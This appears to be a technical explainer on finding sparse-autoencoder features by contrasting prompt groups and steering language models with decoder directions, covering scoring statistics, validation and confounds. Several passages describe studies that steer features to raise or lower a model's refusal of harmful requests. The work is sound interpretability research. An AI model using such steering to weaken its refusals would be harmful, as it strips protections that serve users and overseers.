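# Contrastive feature discovery and decoder-direction steering in language models: methods, validation and pitfalls

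## What are features, decoder directions and steering?

Contrastive feature discovery and decoder-direction steering are the two steps of a method for finding which parts of a language model's internal activity produce a given behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. It uses features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second neural network trained to split the model's activity into many separate parts. Researchers first run the model on two groups of texts that differ in the behaviour, and rank the features by how much more active they are on one group than on the other. They then add a high-ranking feature's direction to the model's internal activity as it runs, and check whether the behaviour changes.

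### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the string and runs the model again.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts take the current vector as input and add their result to it. This running vector, one per token position, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, then converts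 the scores into probabilities.

Information only flows forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's vector at the word "bar" is the same in both sentences, because the words that settle the meaning come later. So it matters at which token a researcher measures a feature. Steering relies on the fact that every layer adds to the stream, so a researcher can add a vector too, and all later layers will take the sum as their input.

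### Why single neurons mix concepts

Single neurons, the units inside a feed-forward part, mostly don't correspond to single concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, describes a typical case: one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Such neurons are called "polysemantic". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that some neurons match one concept cleanly, but that this seems rare in large language models.

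The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends in that direction. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Neurons are the coordinate axes of the space, and the concept directions need not line up with them.

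A layer can represent more features than it has neurons only if few of those features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. The features then interfere, because their directions cannot all be at right angles, and a reading of one picks up some of any other it overlaps with. How severe the interference is depends on how the features are read back. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. A slower search for the smallest set of features that explains the layer's activity can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

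Both hypotheses remain unproven. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic built on them in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but still thought it quite plausible that some concepts occupy higher-dimensional shapes rather than single directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to learn the set. An SAE does this with two steps. Write x for the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder computes the feature activations a, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

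a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero, so no activation is negative. The vector a has far more entries than x, and each entry of a is the activation of one feature. Each feature has one row of W_enc (its encoder vector) and one column of W_dec (its decoder direction). The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of decoder directions weighted by the feature activations.

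Training balances accuracy against sparsity. Templeton and colleagues minimised

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many tokens, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i and λ sets how much sparsity counts. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder direction to match, and the penalty would fall while the reconstruction stayed the same. Nobody supplies the concepts. The SAE sees activations only, and whatever features come out are those that lower this loss.

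The reconstruction x̂ always differs from x. The difference e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, the part of the model's activity that no feature in the dictionary accounts for. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, so as much as 35% may have been in e. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. A search over an SAE's features covers only what the SAE learned, so it can miss a concept.

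Most of the features do not closely match any single neuron in earlier layers. In a random subset from the 1-million-feature SAE, 82% of features had no such neuron whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3.

### Three features in two dimensions

A made-up example shows why a feature needs two vectors. In it, the residual stream has two dimensions and holds three concepts: bridges, San Francisco and tax law. All offsets are zero, and σ turns negative values into zero.

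| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder vector | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 0.8 |
| San Francisco | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 0.8 |
| Tax law | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1 |

The first coordinate on its own is polysemantic, since all three concepts move it.

For a text about San Francisco at strength 2, with no bridge in it, the stream holds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). If the SAE measured "bridges" with the bridge feature's own decoder direction, it would get 1.2, a false alarm, because the two directions overlap. The encoder vector gives 1.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0. Its second entry is negative only to cancel San Francisco. Jørgensen and Hansen, drawing on older work by Haufe and colleagues, make the general point that a good detector's weights also reflect whatever it has to ignore, so the decoder direction is the better candidate for what the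 feature represents.

Steering by adding one unit of the bridge decoder direction gives (2.2, 1.6), where the encoder activations are 1 for bridges and still 2 for San Francisco. Adding the bridge encoder vector instead gives (2.2, 0.85), where the activations are 1.56 for bridges and 1.06 for San Francisco. This raises the bridge activation more, but it also cuts the San Francisco activation by nearly half. Researchers steer with decoder directions because the encoder only determines when a feature fires, while the decoder determines what is added to the stream when it does. Evidence about when a feature fires is therefore evidence about the encoder vector, not the decoder direction that steering adds. The cosine in the table's last column is one of the geometric measurements of a feature in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), where it is called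 encoder–decoder alignment.

The example also produces a reconstruction error. A text with bridges and tax law both at strength 1 puts (0.2, −0.6) in the stream. The encoder outputs 0.65 for bridges and 0.2 for tax law, both too low because the two directions partly cancel. The reconstruction is (0.49, −0.12), which leaves an error of e = (−0.29, −0.48). If such texts are rare, these errors add little to the SAE's training loss.

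### Labels and the logit lens

Training produces numbered features without labels. To label one, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and the SAE, find the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 passages. With millions of features, there are too many for people to read, so a language model usually writes the descriptions and often grades them too. For their hand-picked features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high, but weak ones matched the descriptions less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

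This procedure checks whether the concept is present when the feature fires. It does much less to check whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. A label taken from activating texts also doesn't describe the feature's effect on the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) notes that automated labels capture a feature's topic but not the direction of its effect, so a feature labelled as being about bias may raise or lower bias. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects.

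The logit lens gives a quick look at the output side. It takes a vector from the middle of the model, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly, as if the model had to predict the next token from that vector alone. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for residual-stream vectors. Applied to a decoder direction dᵢ, it reads

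ℓ(dᵢ) = W_unembedᵀ LN(dᵢ)

where LN is the normalisation and ℓ has one entry per vocabulary token. The highest entries are the tokens that the direction favours most. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, keep the top 20. For one feature in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model (Google's open models), the top five are all spellings of "hair" and "hairs".

Skipping the later layers is this method's weakness, because in the real model they transform the vector before it reaches the output. The earlier the feature's layer, the more layers are skipped. Arad and colleagues still found readable token lists for many features as early as the first two layers, but a readable list is only a prediction about what the feature promotes, and testing it requires running the model.

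### Dense steering vectors

Steering is older than SAEs. Researchers had long edited the output of image generators by adding and subtracting internal vectors, and carried the idea over to language models. The simplest recipe needs two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without:

v = (mean of x over texts with the concept) − (mean of x over texts without it)

Adding a multiple of v while the model runs pushes the model towards the concept. Such a vector is "dense" because it generally combines many features at once, including any that differ between the two groups by accident. Suppose, in the two-dimensional example, that every bridge text also concerns San Francisco at equal strength, and the comparison texts contain none of the three concepts. The difference is then (1.6, 0.8), which adds as much San Francisco as bridges. An SAE that had learned both features would list them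 separately, and the researcher could choose between them.

A dense vector requires someone to pick the concept in advance and write texts for it, whereas an SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and the chain of claims

In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. showed that SAEs find interpretable features in small language models. Templeton et al. applied the method to a commercial model and used steering to check the features' labels. They wanted to establish that a feature's concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing its activation produces relevant behaviour.

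The best-known example from Templeton and colleagues is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, and it was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. When the researchers held its activation at ten times the highest value they had seen on the SAE's training data, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic presented the result to a wider audience the same week in a post titled *Golden Gate Claude*. The result is some evidence that the feature's label is right. The label came from texts where the feature was active, but the researchers steered the model on prompts where it was inactive, so the labelling did not guarantee that the two would agree. However, they chose this feature for its straightforward meaning, and they typically had to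 push features beyond their normal range to get interesting results.

A second feature shows the reasoning better because its label took several attempts. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It did not fire on the same typo in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and invalid inputs, so it was not limited to typos. The final label was "errors in code", but this evidence only showed what the feature responds to. Raising the feature on a correct program made the model output a false error message. Pushing it below zero on a faulty program made the model print the result that the correct program would have given.

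Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, call this sequence of labelling from top texts and then steering the standard protocol of the field. A finished study that follows it makes a chain of claims:

1. The feature responds to X, for example to prompts that invite flattery.
2. Steering the feature changes Y, for example how often the model flatters.
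3. So the feature causes Y: when the model flatters of its own accord, this feature is part of the reason.

Claim 1 is an observation about the encoder, and it would look the same if the feature responded instead to something that regularly accompanies X in the texts. Claim 2 comes from an experiment on the decoder direction, often at a strength that the model never reaches by itself. Claim 3 is about the model when nobody is steering it, and it does not follow from the other two. A feature can be highly active and still contribute little to the output. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.12 between how active each feature was and how much the output changed when they removed it.

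## How do contrasting prompts turn up candidate features?

An SAE has tens of thousands of features or more, and a steering experiment can test only some of them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which accompanies a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, divides the methods for choosing features into two types. With automatic interpretation methods, the researcher searches labels that a language model has written for the features. Contrastive methods compare the features' activations on two groups of texts, so wrong labels don't affect the results, but the choice of texts matters heavily.

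### From texts to a ranked list

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the contrast set, for example 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer.
2. Run the model on every text and record the residual stream at one layer.
3. Encode the vector at each token with the SAE, which gives one activation per feature per token.
4. Pool over tokens, so that each feature has one number per text.
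5. Score every feature by how much its numbers differ between the two groups.
6. Rank the features and keep the top of the list.

Studies differ widely in how many features they keep. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) keeps the 300 with the highest contrast scores, then discards those that barely change the model's output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) steers Gemma 2 2B with 100 to 1,500 features at once and includes 32 random selections for comparison. Other studies steer a single feature.

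### Which tokens to measure

A text of 200 tokens gives each feature 200 activations, which step 4 reduces to one number. Suppose one feature has activation 10 on a single token and 0 on the other 199, while another has activation 1 on every token. The first has a mean of 0.05 and a maximum of 10, and the second has 1 for both. Mean pooling therefore favours features that are active throughout a text, while max pooling favours features that activate strongly on even a single token. Longer texts also tend to have higher maxima because they have more tokens on which a feature might fire, so a difference in length alone may raise one group's maxima. Some researchers avoid pooling by using only the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer.

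Researchers also have to choose whether to compare activations on the prompt or on the completion, which is the text the model writes in reply. Activations on the prompt come before the reply, so they can't be a reaction to it, but they may reflect only what the user asked. Activations on the completion are closer to the behaviour. However, the model takes its own words as input while it writes, so a feature that fires on "I'm sorry, but I can't" may be detecting an apology the model has already begun.

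### Five scores that can disagree

Write aᵢ(t) for the pooled activation of feature i on text t, P for the texts with the behaviour and N for the texts without it. The simplest score is the mean difference:

Δᵢ = mean of aᵢ over P − mean of aᵢ over N

Cohen's d divides this by the feature's typical spread within a group:

Cohen's d = Δᵢ / √((Var_P aᵢ + Var_N aᵢ) / 2)

ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the activations and uses only their order. It is the share of all pairs, one text from each group, in which the text with the behaviour has the higher activation:

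AUCᵢ = share of pairs with aᵢ(p) > aᵢ(n) + ½ × share of pairs with aᵢ(p) = aᵢ(n)

A value of 1 means that the feature separates the groups perfectly, and 0.5 is what a useless feature gets on average. A firing-frequency ratio only counts whether the feature fired at all. If it fired on k_P texts of one group and k_N of an equally large other group, the ratio is

Fᵢ = (k_P + 1) / (k_N + 1)

where the added ones prevent division by zero.

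Finally, a composite score combines the size of a difference with its consistency. Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, used

Kᵢ = w₁ |Δᵢ| / maxⱼ|Δⱼ| + w₂ (1 − (Vᵢ − minⱼVⱼ) / (maxⱼVⱼ − minⱼVⱼ))

with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, where Vᵢ is the feature's variance across prompt pairs.

Here is a made-up example with four texts per group, paired in the order listed:

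| Feature | Texts with the behaviour | Texts without it | Mean difference | Cohen's d | AUC | Frequency ratio | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 2 | 1.00 |
| B | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 3.46 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 2.12 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.65 |

The mean difference ranks A first, although A fired on just one text and may be responding to that text's topic. Cohen's d and AUC rank B first, because B is higher on every text with the behaviour than on any text without it. The frequency ratio ranks C first and B last, because B fires on every text. The composite gives the same order as the mean difference, because A scores zero on the consistency term but that term has only half the weight. A feature that never fired would still get 0.5, because constant zero activation counts as perfectly consistent.

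Cohen's d can rank a feature highest for a tiny but consistent difference, even though the feature may contribute almost nothing to the residual stream. Many pipelines therefore combine criteria. *Look Before You Steer* applies max pooling within each prompt, then includes firing frequency in its contrast score. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes two baselines. SDCV scores features by means and variances, while SAE-CAA uses mean differences alone and keeps only the largest and smallest.

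### Encode first, subtract afterwards

There seems to be a shortcut. A dense steering vector is already the difference between two groups, so one could feed it to the SAE's encoder and read off the features. This gives wrong answers, and the encoder's formula shows why. Let wᵢ be the encoder vector of feature i and bᵢ its offset. If the feature is active on two texts with residual-stream vectors x₁ and x₂, the difference between its activations is

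(wᵢ·x₁ + bᵢ) − (wᵢ·x₂ + bᵢ) = wᵢ·(x₁ − x₂)

and the offset cancels. Encoding x₁ − x₂ directly gives σ(wᵢ·(x₁ − x₂) + bᵢ), which still contains the offset and can never be negative.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, measured how serious this problem is. They made a dense vector for corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, from 340 pairs of texts at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The vector was much shorter than ordinary residual-stream vectors, so the offsets dominated the encoding. To check this, they also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no information. Feature 4888 was the strongest for both, with an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and four of the top five features were the same.

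Lengthening the difference vector doesn't help, because subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes the components that residual-stream vectors share regardless of the text, and scaling can't restore them. On random text, for example, residual-stream vectors are strongly negative along the direction of feature 4888, and the feature's offset of 86.20 compensates for this.

The encoder cannot output negative values, which causes a separate error. Of the features that fired on either group, 51.2% were more active on the texts without corrigibility. The steering vector should contain a negative amount of these features, but the encoder outputs zero for them. It can also output a positive value for the wrong feature. For example, feature 14004 was strong on the texts without corrigibility, and its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517. A vector pointing away from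 14004 therefore points towards 3517, and the encoder gave a positive value to 3517 even though it rarely fired on either group.

As a remedy, Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each text separately and then subtracting the feature activations, as in the six steps above. The SAE then receives only the kind of vector it was trained on, and the differences can be positive or negative. However, each difference contains two reconstruction errors instead of one.

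### Harmful prompts against harmless ones

Bhargav and Zhu used their composite score to look for features behind refusals in Llama-3 8B. They took 100 harmful prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that violate government or company policies, and paired them with 100 everyday prompts written by another language model. They encoded layer 25 with an SAE of 65,536 features, but don't state how they pooled over tokens. They planned to suppress features more active on harmful prompts and amplify those more active on harmless ones, so they needed the sign of each difference.

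The published formula can't supply it. Equation 6 of the paper rescales each difference to

(difference − smallest difference) / (largest difference − smallest difference)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Differences of −4, 0 and 6, for example, become 0, 0.4 and 1. None of these is negative, so the rule would suppress all three features. It would also rank the feature with a difference of −4 below the one with no difference at all. Yet the paper's list of top features has number 9000 in third place, with a negative sign. The actual computation must have been different, perhaps a division by the largest absolute difference, which keeps the sign.

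Some of the other numbers are also inconsistent. With weights of 1 and 0.5, no feature can score above 1.5, but the stated cutoff for further testing is 1.7. Feature 35831, which the paper describes as having both the largest difference and the highest consistency, should score exactly 1.5 but is listed at 1.000.

Bhargav and Zhu set the unsteered model's scores to 100 on AIR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and AlpacaEval, which tests general usefulness. Suppressing feature 35831 raised both scores, safety to 118.9 and usefulness to 111.1. Steering the other two features for which they reported results raised safety but lowered usefulness. Amplifying feature 9000 at strength 4 gave 108.8 for safety and 83.7 for usefulness, and suppressing feature 43692 at strength 4 gave 109.8 and 74.1.

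The paper's text reports its headline gains of 18.9% and 11.1% at different strengths, −2 and 4 respectively, so it isn't clear that any single setting achieves both. The authors conclude that their score finds features with a real causal relationship to refusal. Testing that requires a comparison with low-scoring features. They chose one, feature 20000, whose activity hardly differed between the groups, but report no result for it. Feature 43692, supposedly picked for its high score, is missing from the list of the top eight. The harmful prompts used for selection also came from the same benchmark family as those used for evaluation.

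The sign of the effect is also surprising. If a feature that fires on harmful prompts were the model's recognition of harm, suppressing it should make the model refuse less, but here the model refused more. We can't predict from a contrast which way steering will change the model's behavior. If the two groups of prompts come from different sources, we also can't tell from the contrast whether a feature responds to harm or to the wording and style of one source. The next section covers this problem.

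### Paired answers, and features that fire on everything

One way to reduce such differences is to make the two texts nearly identical. In *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and hallucination. Each question had two options, one of which showed the behaviour. They ran each question once with the letter of that option appended and once with the other letter, so the two texts differed in a single token. The models were Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

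Their method, sparse activation steering, produces a whole vector of features:

1. Encode every text with the SAE.
2. For the texts with the behaviour, keep the features that fire on at least a fraction τ of them, and average each feature's non-zero activations. This gives v⁺.
3. Do the same for the texts without the behaviour, which gives v⁻.
4. Set to zero every feature that is present in both.
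5. Subtract: v = v⁺ − v⁻.

In the small example above, only feature C remains when τ = 0.7. A is removed because it fires on only one text in four, and B is removed because it fires on both groups, even though it separates them perfectly. When Bayat and colleagues kept the shared features, steering worked about as well, because subtraction had already brought most of them close to zero. Using only one side of the vector worked worse.

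On held-out questions, the vectors raised the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour, and doubling their strength raised it further. They also increased the behaviour in free-text answers graded by GPT-4o, but the effect was largest in a multiple-choice format, where the prompt listed the answer options and the reply began with "The answer is:". This fits how the features were found. The researchers supplied the answer letter, so the model never had to choose it, and the features represent text in which someone has already given such an answer.

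Some features also appeared in the vectors for more than one behaviour. The vector for refusal shared features with the vector against hallucination, and steering towards refusal reduced hallucinated answers. As the SAE grew from about 16,000 to 1 million features, each behaviour's vector contained fewer features, which Bayat and colleagues took as a sign that larger SAEs separate concepts better.

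Another way to remove features that fire on everything is to compare against text with no meaning. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for features that represent a language such as German, so that steering could make a model write in it. They took 100 sentences in the language and, for each one, a sequence of about the same length made of random tokens from the model's vocabulary. With ρ for the fraction of texts on which a feature fires, they kept the features with

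ρ(sentences) ≥ τ and ρ(random tokens) < τ

and set τ to 1 for their main analysis, so a feature had to fire somewhere in every sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the features that passed the first condition failed the second. They responded to things like punctuation and whitespace. Fewer than five were left for each language. Without the filter, a combined measure of correct language and translation quality fell to about a nineteenth.

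Wong and colleagues then removed the top two features at each layer from the model's activity. This made the model worse at predicting text in the target language but hardly affected other languages, so the features contribute to the model's normal processing of that language. English was the exception, as few features passed the filter and removing them changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suspect that English is mixed up with general concepts in these models. The filter may also be partly responsible, since a vocabulary full of English word pieces would make English features fire on random tokens.

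Their steering vectors averaged 21.8 on the combined measure across three models, compared with 20.5 for a dense steering vector and 30.8 for naming the language in the prompt. On a question-answering task with long English passages, the prompt did worst, scoring 10.8, while their vectors scored 19.4 and the dense vector 18.9. Language is an easy case for this filter because it is present throughout a sentence and absent from noise. In a search for refusal features, filtering with random tokens would remove punctuation features but leave features for weapons or drugs, since random text doesn't contain those topics either.

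### Sorting texts by what the model did

The harmful and harmless prompts above differ in what the user asks. One can instead sort texts by what the model did in response. *CorrSteer* (2025) does this by letting the model answer benchmark questions and marking each answer as a success (y = 1) or a failure (y = 0). It then computes the correlation of each feature's activation on the generated tokens with the outcome:

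rᵢ = Cov(aᵢ, y) / √(Var(aᵢ) Var(y))

With equal numbers of successes and failures, the correlation r equals d/√(d² + 4), where d is Cohen's d, so the two scores rank features in the same order. The paper differs from the earlier pipelines in the texts it uses, arguing that features chosen from prompt tokens may miss what drives the model as it generates text. It uses the correlation only to select features and steering to test their causal effects.

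The result depended heavily on the pooling method. With the maximum over generated tokens, steered Gemma 2 2B refused 60.36% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, up from 46.4%. With the mean, the score was 0%, which the project's page attributes to averaging away features that fire on only a few tokens. The page's headline gain of 27.1% on this benchmark doesn't match the figures in its own table. The setting that scored 60.36% also raised refusals of harmless requests in another benchmark from 2.37% to 21.89%. This would be expected if the selection had found features for refusing in general, since such features would correlate well with success on HarmBench, where refusing is always right.

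*CorrSteer* found that features with negative correlations either didn't help or did severe damage, whereas Bayat and colleagues got better results from using features from both sides of the contrast. The difference may come from how each method subtracts features. Bayat and colleagues' method, sparse activation steering, changes the SAE's activations and resets any negative values to zero, so it can't remove more of a feature than was there. CorrSteer adds fixed vectors to the residual stream whether or not the features are active.

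If the outcome depends strongly on the prompt, correlating with it can still pick up features of the prompt. The design of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen deals with this by using three groups, which they call pools. They asked small language models twenty introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and gave them twenty practical tasks, such as recipes and car repairs. Qwen3-1.7B tended to answer the introspective questions in the vocabulary of philosophy of mind. That was the behaviour to explain, and the researchers detected it by eight nouns, including "consciousness" and "existence". The pools were:

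- A: answers to introspective questions that contain at least one of the nouns (1,633 for Qwen)
- B: answers to introspective questions that contain none of them (367)
- C: answers to the practical tasks, also without the nouns (1,994)

A comparison of A with C would favour any feature that responds to introspective questions, whatever the answer. A comparison of A with B uses the same questions and varies the answer, but it would also pick up incidental differences between answers. The score averages the two:

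sᵢ = ½ [z(ā_A − ā_B)ᵢ + z(ā_A − ā_C)ᵢ]

Here ā is the vector of feature activations, averaged over the tokens of each completion and then over the completions in a pool. The function z subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both taken over all features, which puts the two comparisons on a common scale. Unlike Cohen's d, it doesn't account for how noisy each feature is.

The second comparison changed the ranking. The feature with the largest raw difference between A and C, 31.55, ranked fifteenth in the combined ranking, while the top-ranked feature had a raw difference of 11.87. The A–B comparison needs enough answers of both kinds, but Gemma 2 2B used its typical vocabulary so consistently that only 47 answers were left for pool B.

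The number of strongly specific features also varies by layer, though the activation threshold may explain much of the increase with depth. Among the top 50 features in Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found none at layer 12 but 11 at layers 20 and 24. To count, a feature needed a mean activation of at least 5 in pool A, and activations grow with depth. They report a magnitude of 2.0 for the top feature at layer 12 and 29.1 at layer 24.

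### Chance findings among thousands of features

Any ranking has a top feature, even if the two groups of texts were drawn at random. In the small example, feature B separated four texts from four others perfectly. If activations were pure noise without ties, a given feature would have a 1 in 70 chance of doing this, because there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight texts have the highest values. Among 65,536 such features, about 936 would have an AUC of 1. With ten texts per group, the expected number falls to about 0.35. Even with 100 texts per group, the highest Cohen's d among 65,536 independent noise features with a roughly normal distribution would be about 0.6.

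Real SAE activations are mostly zero and often correlated, so such formulas are only a rough guide. A permutation test makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed. The researcher pools all the texts, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes, scores every feature again and records the highest score. Repeating this many times shows how high the top score gets by chance. The test uses the highest score because the researcher also chose the real candidate for scoring highest.

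Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled the labels 200 times for the A–C difference on Qwen. The highest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43, with 95% of values between 0.60 and 3.34. None of the 200 reached the real maximum of 31.55, which gives p < 0.005. The top-ranked feature's difference of 11.87 is also far above that range. However, the test covers only the raw A–C difference, not the combined score used to rank features. It also rejects only the weak hypothesis that the model's activity is the same when it discusses its fascinations as when it explains how to change a tyre. Shuffling the labels between A and B would have been closer to the question.

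CorrSteer includes a related control that also steers the model with the features found under shuffled labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 52.21% without steering and 55.48% when steered with the real features. Features from shuffled labels lowered the score to 6.24%, and randomly chosen features lowered it to 6.29%. Guessing would give 25%, so the control features probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. The control shows that not just any set of features will do, but it is little evidence of why the selected ones gained three points. It is therefore weak support for the conclusion on the project's page that the real features capture the structure of the task.

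A ranking can also depend on a few unusual texts. Bootstrapping tests for this by drawing texts from each group with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and repeating the ranking on each new sample. A feature's inclusion rate is the fraction of repetitions in which it makes the list. In 500 repetitions on Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's twelve headline features were in the top 50 every time, but their exact positions were much less certain. The first-ranked feature stayed at rank 1 or 2 in 95% of repetitions, while another, used in later experiments, ranged from 3 to 22.

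Both tests treat every text as an independent observation. The roughly 4,000 Qwen completions came from only 40 prompts, and 100 answers to one question have a lot in common. Shuffling or resampling whole prompts would give a better estimate of how the ranking would change with new questions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge the dependence and resample by prompt for some of their steering results.

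The most direct check is to measure the chosen features again on prompts that weren't used to choose them. Their original scores are likely to be too high, because features are chosen partly through luck that doesn't carry over to new prompts. Wong and colleagues used separate sets of sentences for building the vectors, tuning the settings and the final evaluation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selects ten features per task on one part of the prompts, then re-estimates their scores and steers with them on another. The scores were about a hundred times larger than the steering effects, which changed the probability of the answer by a median of 0.02% to 0.09%. The steering steps were small, a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, but the scores still didn't measure how much steering with a feature would change the answer.

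Testing candidate features on held-out prompts only guards against choosing ones that separated the original prompts by chance. If every harmful prompt in a collection comes from the same benchmark, the held-out ones have the same style as the rest, so a feature that detects the style will pass the test.

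## What besides the behaviour could explain the contrast?

Suppose a researcher looks for features behind refusal using 100 harmful prompts that are all commands, such as "Write a virus that deletes files", and 100 harmless prompts that are all questions, such as "What should I cook tonight?" A feature that detects commands is active on every harmful prompt and on no harmless one, so its AUC is 1. It would pass a permutation test, a bootstrap and a test on held-out prompts of the same two types. But it would fire on the harmless command "Write a birthday poem" and not on the harmful question "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?"

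The command form is a confound, something that differs between the two groups along with the behaviour. Every score in the previous section uses only the activations and the group labels, so if all the harmful prompts are commands and none of the harmless ones are, a command detector and a harm detector can get the same score. To tell them apart, the researcher needs harmful questions and harmless commands.

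### Six rival explanations

Confounds in contrast sets mostly come from a few sources. The examples in this table are made up:

| What differs | Contrast set | What a top feature may detect | A text that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring words | Step-by-step reasoning against web text | "Wait", "therefore" | A recipe that tells the cook to wait |
| Style | Flattering replies against neutral ones | Exclamation marks and superlatives | An excited but scathing film review |
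| Topic | Harmful requests against harmless ones | Weapons | A question about a museum's cannons |
| Length | Worked solutions against one-line answers | Any text that goes on for long enough | A long shopping list |
| Chat format | Exam questions against casual chat | Answer options marked A to D | A quiz that a user wrote for a party |
| Dataset source | Prompts from a benchmark against prompts from a language model | One source's habits of phrasing | A harmless prompt in the benchmark's wording |

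Several of these usually occur together. In Bhargav and Zhu's search for refusal features, for example, the harmful prompts came from a benchmark and the harmless ones from a language model, so the groups also differed in topic and probably in length. A feature for the language model's phrasing could separate the two groups just as well as a feature for harm.

Evidence suggests that this happens with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that tell malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes did poorly on prompts unlike their training data, and simple methods that only count short word sequences did about as well as the probes. In controlled experiments with cleaned datasets, Wang and colleagues traced the probes' success to instruction patterns and trigger words. Although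 a probe combines many activations and a contrast ranks features one at a time, the results of both can depend on the same differences between the groups.

The word-counting classifier is also an easy way to check a contrast set. If it can sort the texts into the right groups, a feature that responds only to words could too. The top-ranked features may then be responding only to words, and their high scores are no evidence against this.

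### Why a sparse code favours the cue

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for reasoning. Several earlier papers compared SAE activations on reasoning and non-reasoning text and called the top-ranked features "reasoning features". But written reasoning is full of stock phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", and a feature that detects those phrases would rank just as high.

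Ma and colleagues first give a mathematical argument for why an SAE might represent the stock phrase and lose the reasoning. They write the activation vector on a piece of reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

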